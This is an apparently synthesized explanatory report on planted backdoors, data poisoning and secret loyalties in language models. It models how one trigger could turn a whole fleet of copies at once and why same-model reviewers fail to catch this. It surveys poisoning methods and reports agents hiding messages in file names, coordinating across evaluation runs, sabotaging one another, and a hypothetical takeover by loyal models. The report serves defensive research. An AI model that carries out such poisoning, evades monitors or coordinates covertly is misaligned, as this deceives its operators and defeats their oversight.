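# Planted backdoors and secret loyalties as triggers for simultaneous AI defection

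## What are planted triggers, and how do they differ from emergent ones?

A planted trigger is a cue that somebody has secretly built into an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The model behaves normally until the cue appears, then behaves differently, usually in a harmful way. The cue might be a password, a date, a topic of conversation or a detail of the computer system the model is running on. Companies run thousands of copies of a single model at once, so a cue that reaches many copies could turn many of them against their users within the same hour. Security researchers have studied planted triggers for about a decade. More recently, writers on AI safety have turned to secret loyalties, a more ambitious variant in which the hidden behaviour serves a particular person, company or state. Similar cues can arise by accident during training, and defenders' options depend a good deal on which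 kind they face.

### Weights, training and copies

A language model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine what text or action the model produces from a given input. Programmers don't write the weights by hand. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a computer repeatedly adjusts them until the model is good at predicting text from an enormous collection. In later stages, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, people's ratings of its answers, or tasks that yield a score.

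Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on tampering with AI systems, contrast AI models, which learn from training data, with ordinary software, whose developers write explicit instructions. Security tools can flag a malicious change to code, but malicious behavior learned from training data is spread across the model's weights, where no one can read it like a line of code.

After training, the company loads the same weights onto many machines, so any disposition in the weights is present in every copy of the model. One copy may answer a student's question while another edits a bank's software, but the only relevant difference between them is their input (the conversation, documents and tools). A fleet is all the running copies of one model, together with those of models derived from it.

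### Triggers, payloads and backdoors

A trigger is a feature of the input or surroundings that switches a model from its normal behaviour to a different one, called the payload. A backdoor is a trigger and payload that somebody has deliberately built into a model and hidden from its users.

The standard illustration comes from image recognition. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe an attacker who poisons a model so that a square of white pixels in a picture makes the model give whatever label the attacker wants. The white square is the trigger and the wrong label is the payload. (The guide's own term for the trigger is "backdoor pattern", and it treats "trojan" as near enough a synonym.)

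The same guide adds that the trigger must be rare in normal use. If the white square turned up in every tenth photograph, users would notice the errors. Rarity also makes the backdoor harder to find in testing, because a tester who never supplies the trigger sees only normal behavior.

An attacker can install a backdoor through data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Someone with inside access can also tamper directly with the training process or the weights.

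Banerjee and Aarne open their report with an invented case set in 2028. Foreign intelligence officers slip poisoned code into public repositories, and a popular coding agent learns from it. The agent then introduces subtle, exploitable bugs at a low rate (the payload), but only where stylistic markers suggest American software (the trigger). Nobody has to send the agent a signal, because the markers are already present where it works. Since millions of engineers use the same agent, one act of poisoning reaches banks, defence contractors and government agencies at the same time.

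### Secret loyalties

The bugs in that story serve a foreign government, but the agent can produce them without any notion of the government or its interests. A secret loyalty requires more of the model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor without operators, auditors or users knowing of it. The paper calls that actor the principal, and its examples include a hostile state and an executive at an AI company. Secrecy matters because critics and customers can object to a published rule that a model should favour someone, but not to a rule they don't know exists.

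Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (2026) distinguishes secret loyalties from standard backdoors by what the attacker specifies. In a standard backdoor, the attacker fixes both the cue and the response at training time, for example by training the model to insert vulnerable code when the prompt mentions a certain year. In a secret loyalty, the attacker installs a general goal, such as advancing X's interests, and the model works out the rest in each situation. Unlike a standard backdoor, this requires the model to have some representation of who X is and what X wants, recognise an opportunity, estimate the risk of discovery and select an action that fits.

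*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay comparing planted motives with accidental ones, lists three ways a model can show loyalty to a principal. The model may actively promote the principal's interests, it may work harder or ignore its usual limits when a task seems to come from the principal, or it may just flatter and over-trust the principal. The essay also distinguishes loyalty from shared values. If the principal cares about animal welfare, a model that cares about animals for their own sake happens to please the principal but is not loyal to them. A loyal model promotes animal welfare because the principal wants it, and would presumably stop if the principal lost interest.

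### Two dimensions of hidden behaviour

Kwon and colleagues place secret loyalties on two scales, which the research organisation Forethought summarises in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. Activation breadth is the range of situations that set off the hidden behaviour, from a narrow trigger that the attacker defined to the model's continuous assessment of its situation. Action breadth is how much freedom the model has to choose the harmful action, from one pre-specified act to any act it chooses. Ordinary backdoors are at the narrow end of both scales.

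| Case | Activation breadth | Action breadth |
|---|---|---|
| A password releases one fixed command | Very narrow | Very narrow |
| A date releases an open-ended mission | Narrow | Broad |
| A loyalty acts only when one politician's interests arise | Fairly narrow: a subject, in any wording | Fairly narrow: one kind of act, in the model's own words |
| A loyalty weighs every situation | Broad | Broad |

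In the textbook backdoor, a password triggers a fixed command. Anyone who knows the password can type it in and confirm within seconds that the backdoor exists.

The date is an equally simple cue, but the behaviour it triggers is complex, because the model then pursues whatever seems to serve its principal. Kwon's essay treats a similar case, a loyalty activated by a password, as a hybrid. Defenders can still look for a cue, as with any backdoor, but after activation they face a model that reasons towards a goal. Unlike a password, which someone has to deliver to each copy, a date can trigger every copy that has access to a calendar.

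Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built an example of the third case. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, to encourage users towards extreme harmful actions that favour a particular politician, but only under narrow conditions. Its place on the map is a matter of degree. Many different sentences can raise a politician's interests, so the trigger is broader than any password, though most conversations don't raise them. The model words its own encouragement, but the attacker chose the kind of behaviour in advance.

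In the last case the model constantly looks for chances to act. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), describes such a model as using its full strategic awareness to pursue the hidden goal, with no password involved. The word "trigger" fits less well here. As Kwon observes, the model acts when it judges that conditions are favourable, so an investigator has no fixed feature to find. Copies with this kind of loyalty would therefore probably not act in unison by default, but each when its own circumstances looked right, unless an event visible to all of them prompted them to act together. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models did not yet have the situational awareness and agency for this sort of scheming, but might acquire them soon.

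None of the four cases combines broad activation with narrow action. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee (2026) gives the example of a model that drops its normal refusals whenever a task would benefit the principal, but does nothing else on the principal's behalf. Banerjee is mainly concerned with loyalties that are broad in activation or action.

One of Davidson's attacks is hard to place on the map. In it, a password removes all safety restrictions, and the model then obeys whatever instructions follow. The activation is narrow and the possible actions are almost unlimited. But action breadth, strictly defined, measures the model's discretion, and in this attack a human chooses the actions.

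### Where a hidden motive comes from, and what it is for

Every example so far has involved an attacker, but hidden motives can also form in training without one. The essay on schemer motivations argues that writers tend to conflate a hidden motive's origin with its content. (In this field, a "schemer" is a model that conceals its aims from its developers in order to pursue them.) Somebody may have planted the motive, or it may have arisen by accident. Its content may be loyalty to a principal or something else. The essay gives an example of each combination.

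| | Loyalty to a principal | Some other motive |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | An employee of an AI company tampers with late-stage training data to make the model loyal to that employee | An extremist poisons pre-training data to insert an ideology |
| Accidental | A poorly designed reward leaves the model loyal to the company's chief executive | Training on scored tasks leaves the model with a drive for self-preservation |

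By the essay's estimate, most of the probability lies in two of the four cells, planted loyalties and accidental motives of other kinds. The conflation therefore does little harm in casual discussion, but the other two cells still deserve some attention.

The essay considers a planted ideology unlikely because few people both hold a deeply unpopular creed and can subvert a model's training. Far more of the people who can do so are self-interested, including most employees of the companies concerned. This reasoning applies well to insiders but less well to outsiders, who can get text into pre-training data by publishing it on the web. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a lone security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, weakened the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by using public code repositories to get text into its training data.

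The essay describes plausible ways a model could become loyal to someone by accident. A model that knows which company made it needs to learn little more to arrive at "serve the head of that company". Loyalty to one's creator is also common among the people and fictional characters in training data. The essay suggests that something like this may explain why Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before answering. If such loyalties do arise by accident, an auditor who finds one cannot conclude from that alone that someone planted it.

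### Emergent triggers and correlated defection

The grid classifies motives, but a trigger can exist without one. For example, a model might emit one fixed command when it reads a password, without having any goal. The distinction between planted and emergent therefore applies to triggers separately from motives. A planted trigger is one that someone deliberately put into the model. An emergent trigger arises unintentionally from ordinary training. It produces context-dependent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour that appears only in some situations and does not reflect a goal held across all of them.

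*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes an incident that gives an idea of what an emergent trigger looks like. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents left one another messages in file names, and some reasoned that they should carry on because their peers were doing it. No one had planted that response. Anderson is careful about how much the peers' example explains, since an agent would probably have come across the messages only if it was already looking for a way to cheat. The case is therefore only suggestive evidence of a clean emergent trigger. It is better evidence that many agents can go wrong together while pursuing only the answers to a test.

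Correlated defection means many copies of an AI model acting against their legitimate operators at about the same time because of a shared cause. It is enough for the copies to respond alike to the same cue, even if they have no shared plan, do not communicate and had no hostile aim beforehand. Copies with identical weights are prone to respond alike; *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) found that a second instance of the same model adds almost no independent evidence to the first. Anderson expects "sudden turns" of this kind when many agents share an environment, such as a company's main code repository, and some feature of it sets them off. The features Anderson lists include backdoor triggers and associations that training left behind by chance.

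Planted and emergent triggers could look identical to an operator watching the fleet, since the same cue appears and the same copies misbehave. The rest of this inquiry compares them on three points to show what changes when a person, rather than the training process, is the source of the trigger.

The first difference between planted and emergent triggers is how easily defenders can detect them. A person who plants a trigger has to tamper with something defenders control, and may leave traces in logs, data or weights. But that person can also study the defenders' audits and practice evading them, which a training process cannot do.

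Planted and emergent triggers also differ in who controls them. Someone knows the cue for a planted trigger and may be able to choose when it appears, whereas no one controls an emergent trigger unless someone discovers it and decides to use it.

Finally, planted and emergent triggers need different remedies. Companies can discourage people from planting triggers by restricting access to training systems, and courts can do so by punishing offenders. Neither measure prevents triggers that emerge by accident during training, and the next training run may reproduce them for the same reasons.

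## How could one trigger turn a whole fleet at once?

Many copies of a model defect together when they have the same weights, encounter the same trigger and respond to it in much the same way. The first condition is usually met, since a company runs one set of weights on all its machines. The other two are less certain, because the trigger has to reach the copies, and a copy that encounters it may still behave normally.

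### Same weights, same cue, similar response

Copies of a model with the same weights compute the same probabilities for the next word when given exactly the same input. Software then usually picks among the likely words at random, so two copies can word an answer differently. When Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, turned off this random choice for six openly available models, repeated runs matched byte for byte. Small differences in how a model is run can still change its output. In the same experiments, changing only the number of requests that a machine processed together switched about 4% of test answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

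A trigger can turn a whole fleet even if the copies don't all produce the same words. Training that installs a backdoor pushes a model towards one kind of response whenever the cue is present, so ten thousand copies could all commit sabotage while phrasing it differently. The share of copies that produce the payload depends on how strongly training linked it to the cue and how strongly the rest of the input favours other responses.

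To turn a whole fleet, a cue must not only affect copies of a model but push them in the same direction across different tasks. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same questions under different dates in 2024. Accuracy moved by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on mathematical reasoning, though none of the multiple-choice questions depended on the date. But a date that raised a model's score on one set of questions was about as likely to lower as to raise its score on another, so the effect was noise. Someone who plants a trigger trains the model to respond consistently across tasks, while ordinary training could produce that consistency only by accident.

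### Cues that are public facts

A date is probably the easiest cue to deliver, because the companies' own software already supplies it. Many models receive a block of text called the system prompt before the user's first message, and users usually don't see it. Zahran and colleagues found that recent models from Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and OpenAI come with templates that write a date into this text, almost always today's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 could state the date even when they left the system prompt empty, because the company's server supplied it. Neither team planted a trigger or saw a model defect, but their findings show that one cue already reaches many copies every day without anyone having to send it.

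The date doesn't reach every copy. The templates for IBM's Granite and for Mistral's model add it only if the customer has not written their own system prompt. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports that models have no consistent notion of the current year, and that a system prompt could shift the year they stated to a chosen target with up to 94.6% accuracy. A copy therefore relies on the date somebody gives it, which may be wrong or missing. Server clocks in different time zones could also spread a midnight trigger over several hours.

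News events can serve as cues too, but only for copies that read the news.

Some planted triggers don't go off in every copy of a model at the same time. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by conversation length. In conversations below 500 tokens (word fragments), the model produced the malicious output 1% of the time. As a conversation grew, an ordinary user could trigger the backdoor without typing anything unusual. Every copy of such a model has the same backdoor, but conversations reach the threshold at different times, so the defections would be scattered over days or weeks.

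### Cues in a shared workplace

A trigger in a shared file reaches each copy that opens the file. Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, calls this route "environment-agent spread" and lists code repositories and very common websites as shared places. How many copies turn, and how close together in time, depends on how many work in that place and how often they read the file.

The system prompt is the extreme case because every conversation on a service starts with it. One edit to it reaches each copy of the model behind the service with that copy's next request.

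Something close to this happened at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, when someone changed the prompt of xAI's Grok bot, which answers users on the social network X. Newsday (2025) reported that the bot then kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about a streaming service, video games and baseball. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, sent it a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. Golbeck pointed out that the bot's replies made nearly identical points, although chatbot output usually varies.

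xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company admitted that its review process for prompt changes had failed to stop it, because someone had circumvented that process. It was not the first such edit. In February of that year xAI had blamed an employee for changing Grok's instructions without asking anyone, after the bot received orders to censor criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump.

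The May edit added an instruction that affected answers to all sorts of questions with no secret cue, and users noticed at once. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that the replies stopped within a few hours. Because the edit left the weights unchanged, xAI could reverse it by restoring the old text, without retraining. The case is therefore evidence only about how a trigger could be delivered. One insider bypassed review and altered a service for its users everywhere. An insider who knew the password to a planted backdoor could use the same access to send that password to every copy of the model.

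### Cues that pass from copy to copy

Copies also write to one another, in messages, shared files and notes for later sessions. Tom Davidson's note for Forethought describes how a password might spread this way inside an AI company where AI systems do nearly all the research. An insider, who may be the attacker, places the password in the codebase or the system prompt. Copies that see it begin to pursue a hidden goal and pass the password to the copies they deal with, until most copies have seen it. They then tamper with the development of the next models to make them secretly loyal too, and the later models eventually seize power. Davidson offers this as a rough research note and thinks such attacks could become catastrophic only once AI matches human experts at AI research.

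Whether a chain like this grows or dies out depends on how many new copies each turned copy reaches. If each passes the password to two others, and no copy receives it twice, there will be 8,191 turned copies after twelve rounds, including the first. If each reaches only half a copy on average, the chain dies out after about two copies, including the first.

Experiments on whether ideas spread between AI agents give mixed results. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues gave one agent in each team of six coding agents a system prompt containing an ideology and an urge to spread it. When that agent could message all the others, a doctrine of AI supremacy took hold among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. When it could message only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest, the ideas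 mostly failed to spread beyond that second agent. A brief warning in the system prompt stopped nearly all spread. Anderson concludes that the danger is easy to mitigate for now, but suspects that the ideas tested in the laboratory may poorly represent those that would take hold in a real swarm. More recently, *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found that models given a misaligned prompt passed the misalignment on to later sessions in 58% of runs.

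AI models can influence each other without any visible message. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) arranged six copies of one model in a chain and told the first to favour a three-digit number that the model associates with lions. Copies further along named the lion as their favourite animal more often than usual, even though the team discarded every conversation that mentioned lions. The effect weakened at each step. Because the link between number and animal is specific to each model, a different model in the chain could come to favour the number without acquiring the bias towards lions. This kind of bias would therefore spread more easily through a fleet of identical copies than through a mixed group.

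None of these three teams used a model with a planted password, so their results bear on Davidson's scenario only indirectly. A password should spread more easily than an ideology in one respect, because the disposition it triggers is already in the weights. No copy of the model has to be persuaded, and the password works as well at the sixth step as at the first. But every copy along the way has to reproduce it exactly, and once defenders learn the password, they can search every message for it.

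Keeping the copies apart would stop a trigger from spreading between them, but that may be hard to do. Anderson reports that the UK AI Security Institute caught instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other evaluation runs, much as OpenAI's agents had done through file names during their attack on Hugging Face. A date could turn copies within hours, but a password spreading through a company's messages would take longer, and somebody might notice before it reached every copy.

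### Seven a day, or seven thousand at once

Some arithmetic shows why a shared cue matters so much. The figures are invented. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a model, and a cue appears on any given day with probability 0.001. Every copy sees it, and each copy that sees it has a 70% chance of acting against its operator. The average number of defections is then

10,000 × 0.001 × 0.7 = 7 per day.

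Suppose a second fleet of the same size has no shared cue. Each copy defects on any given day with probability 0.0007, independently of the others. The average is again 10,000 × 0.0007 = 7 defections per day.

| | Independent copies | Copies with a shared cue |
|---|---|---|
| Average defections per day | 7 | 7 |
| Typical day | Between about 2 and 12 | None |
| Chance that a year passes with no defections | Practically zero | About 69% |
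| Chance per year of a day with some 7,000 defections | Practically zero | About 31% |
| Correlation between any two copies | 0 | About 0.70 |

In the independent fleet, a day with 20 or more defections would happen about once every sixty years. In the other fleet, no copies defect on 999 days in 1,000, and on the remaining day about 7,000 do, give or take a hundred. The chance of a year without such a day is 0.999 to the power of 365, or about 0.69, so the chance of at least one is about 31%.

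Operators of the independent fleet would see a handful of incidents in the first week and could start looking for the cause, whereas operators of the other fleet would most likely see no incidents all year and might reasonably but wrongly take that as evidence of safety.

The correlation follows from the same numbers. Write q for the probability that the cue appears (0.001) and a for the probability that a copy acts when it does (0.7). Score each copy 1 on a day when it defects and 0 otherwise. One copy defects with probability qa = 0.0007. Two particular copies both defect with probability qa² = 0.00049, because the cue has to appear only once for the pair and then each has to act. If they were independent, the probability would be (qa)², about one in two million instead of one in two thousand. The correlation is the difference between those two probabilities, divided by the variance of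 a single copy's score:

correlation = (qa² − q²a²) / (qa − q²a²) = a(1 − q) / (1 − qa) = (0.7 × 0.999) / 0.9993 ≈ 0.70.

When the cue is rare, the correlation is almost exactly a, the chance that a copy responds. Making the cue rarer therefore doesn't reduce the correlation. With a cue ten times as rare, the average falls to 0.7 defections a day and the yearly chance of a mass defection falls to about 3.6%, but 7,000 copies still defect when the cue appears.

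Insurers care about the difference between average losses and simultaneous ones. Li, Sarna and Lin, who work for the reinsurer Munich Re and its affiliate Hartford Steam Boiler, define the correlation between two models' errors in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) by scoring each classification 1 if wrong and 0 if right. They warn that models which different firms adapt from one foundation model are likely to inherit its defects. In this report, a fleet includes such adapted models, and a trigger that survives the adaptation could make them defect together too.

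### Why copies make poor checks on one another

A company might have a second copy of a model review everything the first one does. This example generously assumes that a reviewer working normally catches every harmful act, and that a reviewer that has turned catches none.

Having copies review each other's work is very effective when they defect independently. Seven copies defect on an average day, but the chance that a given one's reviewer has also defected is only 0.0007, so a harmful act gets past review about once in 200 days. With a shared cue, whatever turns the worker usually turns the reviewer too. Of the 7,000 harmful acts on the day the cue appears, reviewers let through 70%, or 4,900. Requiring approval from three copies instead of one would still let through about 2,400.

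This result depends on the reviewer also seeing the cue, and on a turned reviewer approving a turned colleague's work. The reviewer will see the cue if it is a date, and usually if it is in the file under review, but a reviewer that sees only a short summary of the work might never see it. A model loyal to a principal might well approve a colleague's work if it recognises that the work helps the principal, but a model trained to issue one fixed command when it reads a password has no particular reason to do so. In the variant where a password removes all restrictions, Forethought's note points out that the attacker could take over the monitoring models that might otherwise report the attack.

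An operator may not notice that review has failed. According to Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, correlated failure can look just like genuine agreement, with several agents confidently reaching the same conclusion and none raising an alarm. Anderson concludes that the monitor should always be a different model from the one it watches, and ideally from a different family. Anderson adds that companies usually use a different model, but seldom one from a different family.

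### Acting at once without acting in concert

Seven thousand copies that defect together without a plan are limited in what they can do. If the payload is narrow, each copy does the same small thing wherever it is, and none takes on the difficult part of a larger job. That can still be enough when the damage adds up, as with thousands of deliberate bugs or leaked passwords, but it is much less suited to anything that requires steps in a particular order.

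Identical weights don't guarantee cooperation either. In an experiment Anderson describes, Anthropic gave Claude agents working in the same codebase conflicting instructions about which programming language to convert it to. The agents tried to shut each other down and escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware. Copies with a shared secret loyalty would have a common purpose, unlike these agents, but they would still have to divide the work and avoid getting in each other's way. Anderson considers correlated failures less dangerous than coordinated scheming, but thinks AI companies underestimate them.

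The example also assumed that all 10,000 copies see the cue, but in practice they read different things. If only one copy in ten sees it, at random, the correlation between two copies drops to about 0.07. That would look negligible in a test of a few pairs, yet about 700 copies still act on the same day. Exposure is unlikely to be random, though. If the cue is in one customer's codebase, that customer's copies may all see it while no others do, causing a mass defection for that customer alone.

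A copy can also see the cue without being able to do harm. On the trigger date, a copy that writes software with access to a company's servers can carry out a payload that involves software, but a copy helping someone plan dinner can't.

### Would other companies' models turn too?

Banerjee argues that planted loyalties should not correlate across developers. A model is loyal to some John Doe only if somebody succeeded in making it so, and one attacker is unlikely to get into every leading AI company. If Anthropic's model is secretly loyal to John Doe, OpenAI's probably isn't, and can be used to check the Anthropic model's work. Accidental misalignment could be different. Banerjee reasons that the difficulty of aligning AI does not depend on the company, so if it is very hard, all the companies fail, and if it is easy, they all succeed. Their results would differ only if the difficulty fell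 somewhere in between.

There is good evidence that models from different developers make similar ordinary mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated the weaker ones because it marked errors they shared as correct. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and suggests overlapping public training data as one cause.

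Figures like these can overstate how alike models are. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models will seem to agree too much if both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong, even if nothing else connects them. The forecasting figure has a similar problem. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models are forecasting the same outcome, so a surprising event pushes all three errors in the same direction.

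More importantly, models can make the same mistakes without sharing a loyalty, so the evidence does little to weaken Banerjee's claim that a rival's model would lack the planted motive. It does suggest that the rival's model could overlook the same subtle bug, especially if the disloyal model picked one that models tend to miss.

Two companies' models might both have accidentally learned a general tendency to misbehave and still respond to different triggers. The date experiments give weak evidence of this, since they measured accuracy rather than misconduct. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared pairs of models, a given date moved both models' scores in the same direction only 51% of the time, about what chance would produce, and models from the same family agreed no more often. If emergent triggers are just as specific to each model, two companies' fleets could both be unsafe without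 turning on the same day.

Banerjee allows two exceptions to the argument about planted loyalties. One actor might compromise every leading company, or one company might get so far ahead that no other model is good enough to check its work. Banerjee thinks the second is more likely than not. It would remove the independent checker rather than make loyalties correlate, but the effect on the company's customers would be about as bad.

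By poisoning public data, one actor could reach several companies without breaking into any of them. Developers collect text from largely the same websites, so one attacker's poisoned text may end up in several training runs. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites work showing that web-scale poisoning is practical at modest cost. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack that works across model families and can plant backdoors. These results make a shared planted trigger plausible, but they don't show that one batch of public text would leave the same trigger in several finished commercial products. Each developer filters and mixes its data differently and then trains further in its own way.

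Cross-checking could still help if the attacker only partly succeeded. Suppose the poisoning worked fully on one company's model, but another's responded to the cue only 10% of the time. On the day of the 7,000 harmful acts, reviewers running the second model would let through about 700, compared with 4,900 for reviewers running the first.

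## What kinds of trigger have researchers managed to plant?

Researchers have planted triggers in the form of passphrases, dates, conversation topics and the length of a chat. Most of these triggers set off simple behavior, such as producing a fixed command or nonsense text. An attacker's options depend on their access. Anyone can publish text that a developer may later collect for training. Contractors can supply examples for fine-tuning, the smaller rounds of training that follow pre-training. A few insiders and suppliers can change the model's weights directly.

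### Text on the public web

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so that share would soon amount to more poisoned web pages than anyone could plausibly publish, and dilution therefore looked like a defence.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary prose, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the phrase appeared, then produce gibberish.

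Two hundred and fifty poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor in models of every size tested, though 100 were too few. The number needed didn't grow even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the model with 13 billion weights, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that someone tampering with Wikipedia could reach about 0.27% of a widely used training collection, a share about 1,700 times as large.

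The number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share of the training data because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. The same pattern held when the team trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger. It also held in fine-tuning, where the trigger made the model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. That backdoor worked about as well with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

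These results show that an outsider could plant a simple triggered response, at least in a model fresh from pre-training. Commercial models go through much more training before release, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive it. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German. But *Sleeper Agents* (2024) found that backdoors added in fine-tuning could survive safety training. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) also cites new work by Hu and colleagues in which poisoned pre-training data gave agents a command-running backdoor that survived clean post-training. That result makes poisoning through web text considerably more worrying than the gibberish experiments alone would.

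### Examples that look harmless

Anyone who read one of the gibberish documents would notice something wrong. Fine-tuning examples can be much less conspicuous, because a model can infer something from the whole set that no single example contains.

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues planted a trigger that made a model adopt a whole character. According to a commenter on Kwon's essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, they fine-tuned the model on innocuous biographical details about Adolf Hitler, such as the name of his dog, without ever naming him. The model inferred whom the details fitted and answered as Hitler, but only when the request asked for a reply in special tags, which served as the trigger. Most of the character came from the model's earlier training.

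A defender who knows what the examples imply together can still catch this kind of data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a full description of the attack and asked it to screen the Hitler examples. It flagged all of them. It also flagged every example in a second set from Betley and colleagues, built around Israeli dishes, which a check for unusual word frequencies had missed completely. A real defender would rarely have such a description.

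In subliminal learning, the training data seem to have no connection with what the model learns. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the design. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a second copy of the same model, the "student", on the rest. When they then ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says the cat.

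Nief and colleagues found the effect to be fragile. In the open models they tested, it appeared only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the system prompt, which became a trigger although nobody had designed it as one. In one test, the trait was a fondness for wolves, and the students were trained under a system prompt that named ChatGPT. They mentioned wolves in 97.9% of their answers under that same prompt, 13% with no system prompt (compared with 8.9% for the untrained model), and 0.9% under a prompt that named Qwen. However, Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the finding about LoRA may not apply to those models.

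A more serious drawback for an attacker is that the original effect nearly vanishes when teacher and student come from different model families, so the attacker would need the victim's own base model.

### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues removed that drawback by replacing the numbers with ordinary questions and answers. They told the teacher to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer general questions concisely. Then they deleted every answer with a detectable reference to the target, using about 100 word patterns and three passes by a language model that had been told about the attack. The remaining data looks like training to give short answers. In one example, the question is what 15 degrees Celsius is in Fahrenheit, and the answer is "59°".

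Student models from a different family than the teacher still picked up the preference. After OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was trained on answers written by Google's Gemma 3, it named Reagan about 80% of the time when asked for its favourite in the relevant category. The figure for the United Kingdom was about 50%. Models trained on clean data almost never gave these answers.

The team tried to clean the data with eleven defences, some unrealistically strong. None of the main filters flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as in clean data. Even when another model reworded every answer, GPT-4.1 still named Reagan 60% of the time. One classifier, trained on actual poisoned examples, stopped the attack for Stalin but failed for the other three targets. Draganov and colleagues suspect that models share subtle associations between styles of wording and particular subjects, but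 they have not identified what carries the signal.

The team also tested a version with a trigger. For half of a 50,000-example dataset, they had a persona that admired Reagan reword the questions and a persona that admired Catholicism write the answers, and again removed all explicit references to either. The trained models named Catholicism as their favourite religion more often when the question mentioned Reagan. Mentioning the United States had a weaker effect, and mentioning unrelated subjects such as jazz had a weaker one still. Because other subjects also had some effect, this kind of trigger is harder to control than a password. The reverse pairing, with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the preference, worked much less well, so an attacker could not rely on being able to link any cue to any sentiment.

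Draganov and colleagues found that their attack depended on the percentage of poisoned examples. Poisoning 2,000 examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked as well as poisoning 4,000 in 10,000. This suggests that 250 innocent-looking web pages, the number of documents in the attack by Souly and colleagues, would not be enough to plant a preference that nobody can filter out. Someone who posts pages on the web can't supply 40% of a company's training text, but a contractor who provides an entire fine-tuning dataset could.

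### A trigger with no words in it

All of these triggers depend on what the input says, but *MetaBackdoor* shows that the length of a conversation can also be a trigger. A language model has to keep track of word order, and the position information it uses to do this also reveals how long the input is. About 90 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to teach a model to misbehave above a certain length, with an average success rate of 91%. The attacker in this study can add examples to the fine-tuning data but has no control over the weights or the training process.

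To check that the model was responding to position, the researchers kept the text the same and changed only the position numbers that accompany each word. On short inputs, well below the threshold, the model gave the attacker's answer 24% of the time, which was how often that answer was correct. The rate rose to 82% when they doubled the spacing between the numbers and to 100% when they tripled it.

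One payload was to reveal the system prompt, which often contains a company's private instructions. The backdoored model disclosed prompts it had never seen in training, including strings of random characters. It had therefore learned to copy out whatever prompt it was given, rather than a fixed piece of text. This is a small step up in action breadth, because the attacker specified the act but not its content.

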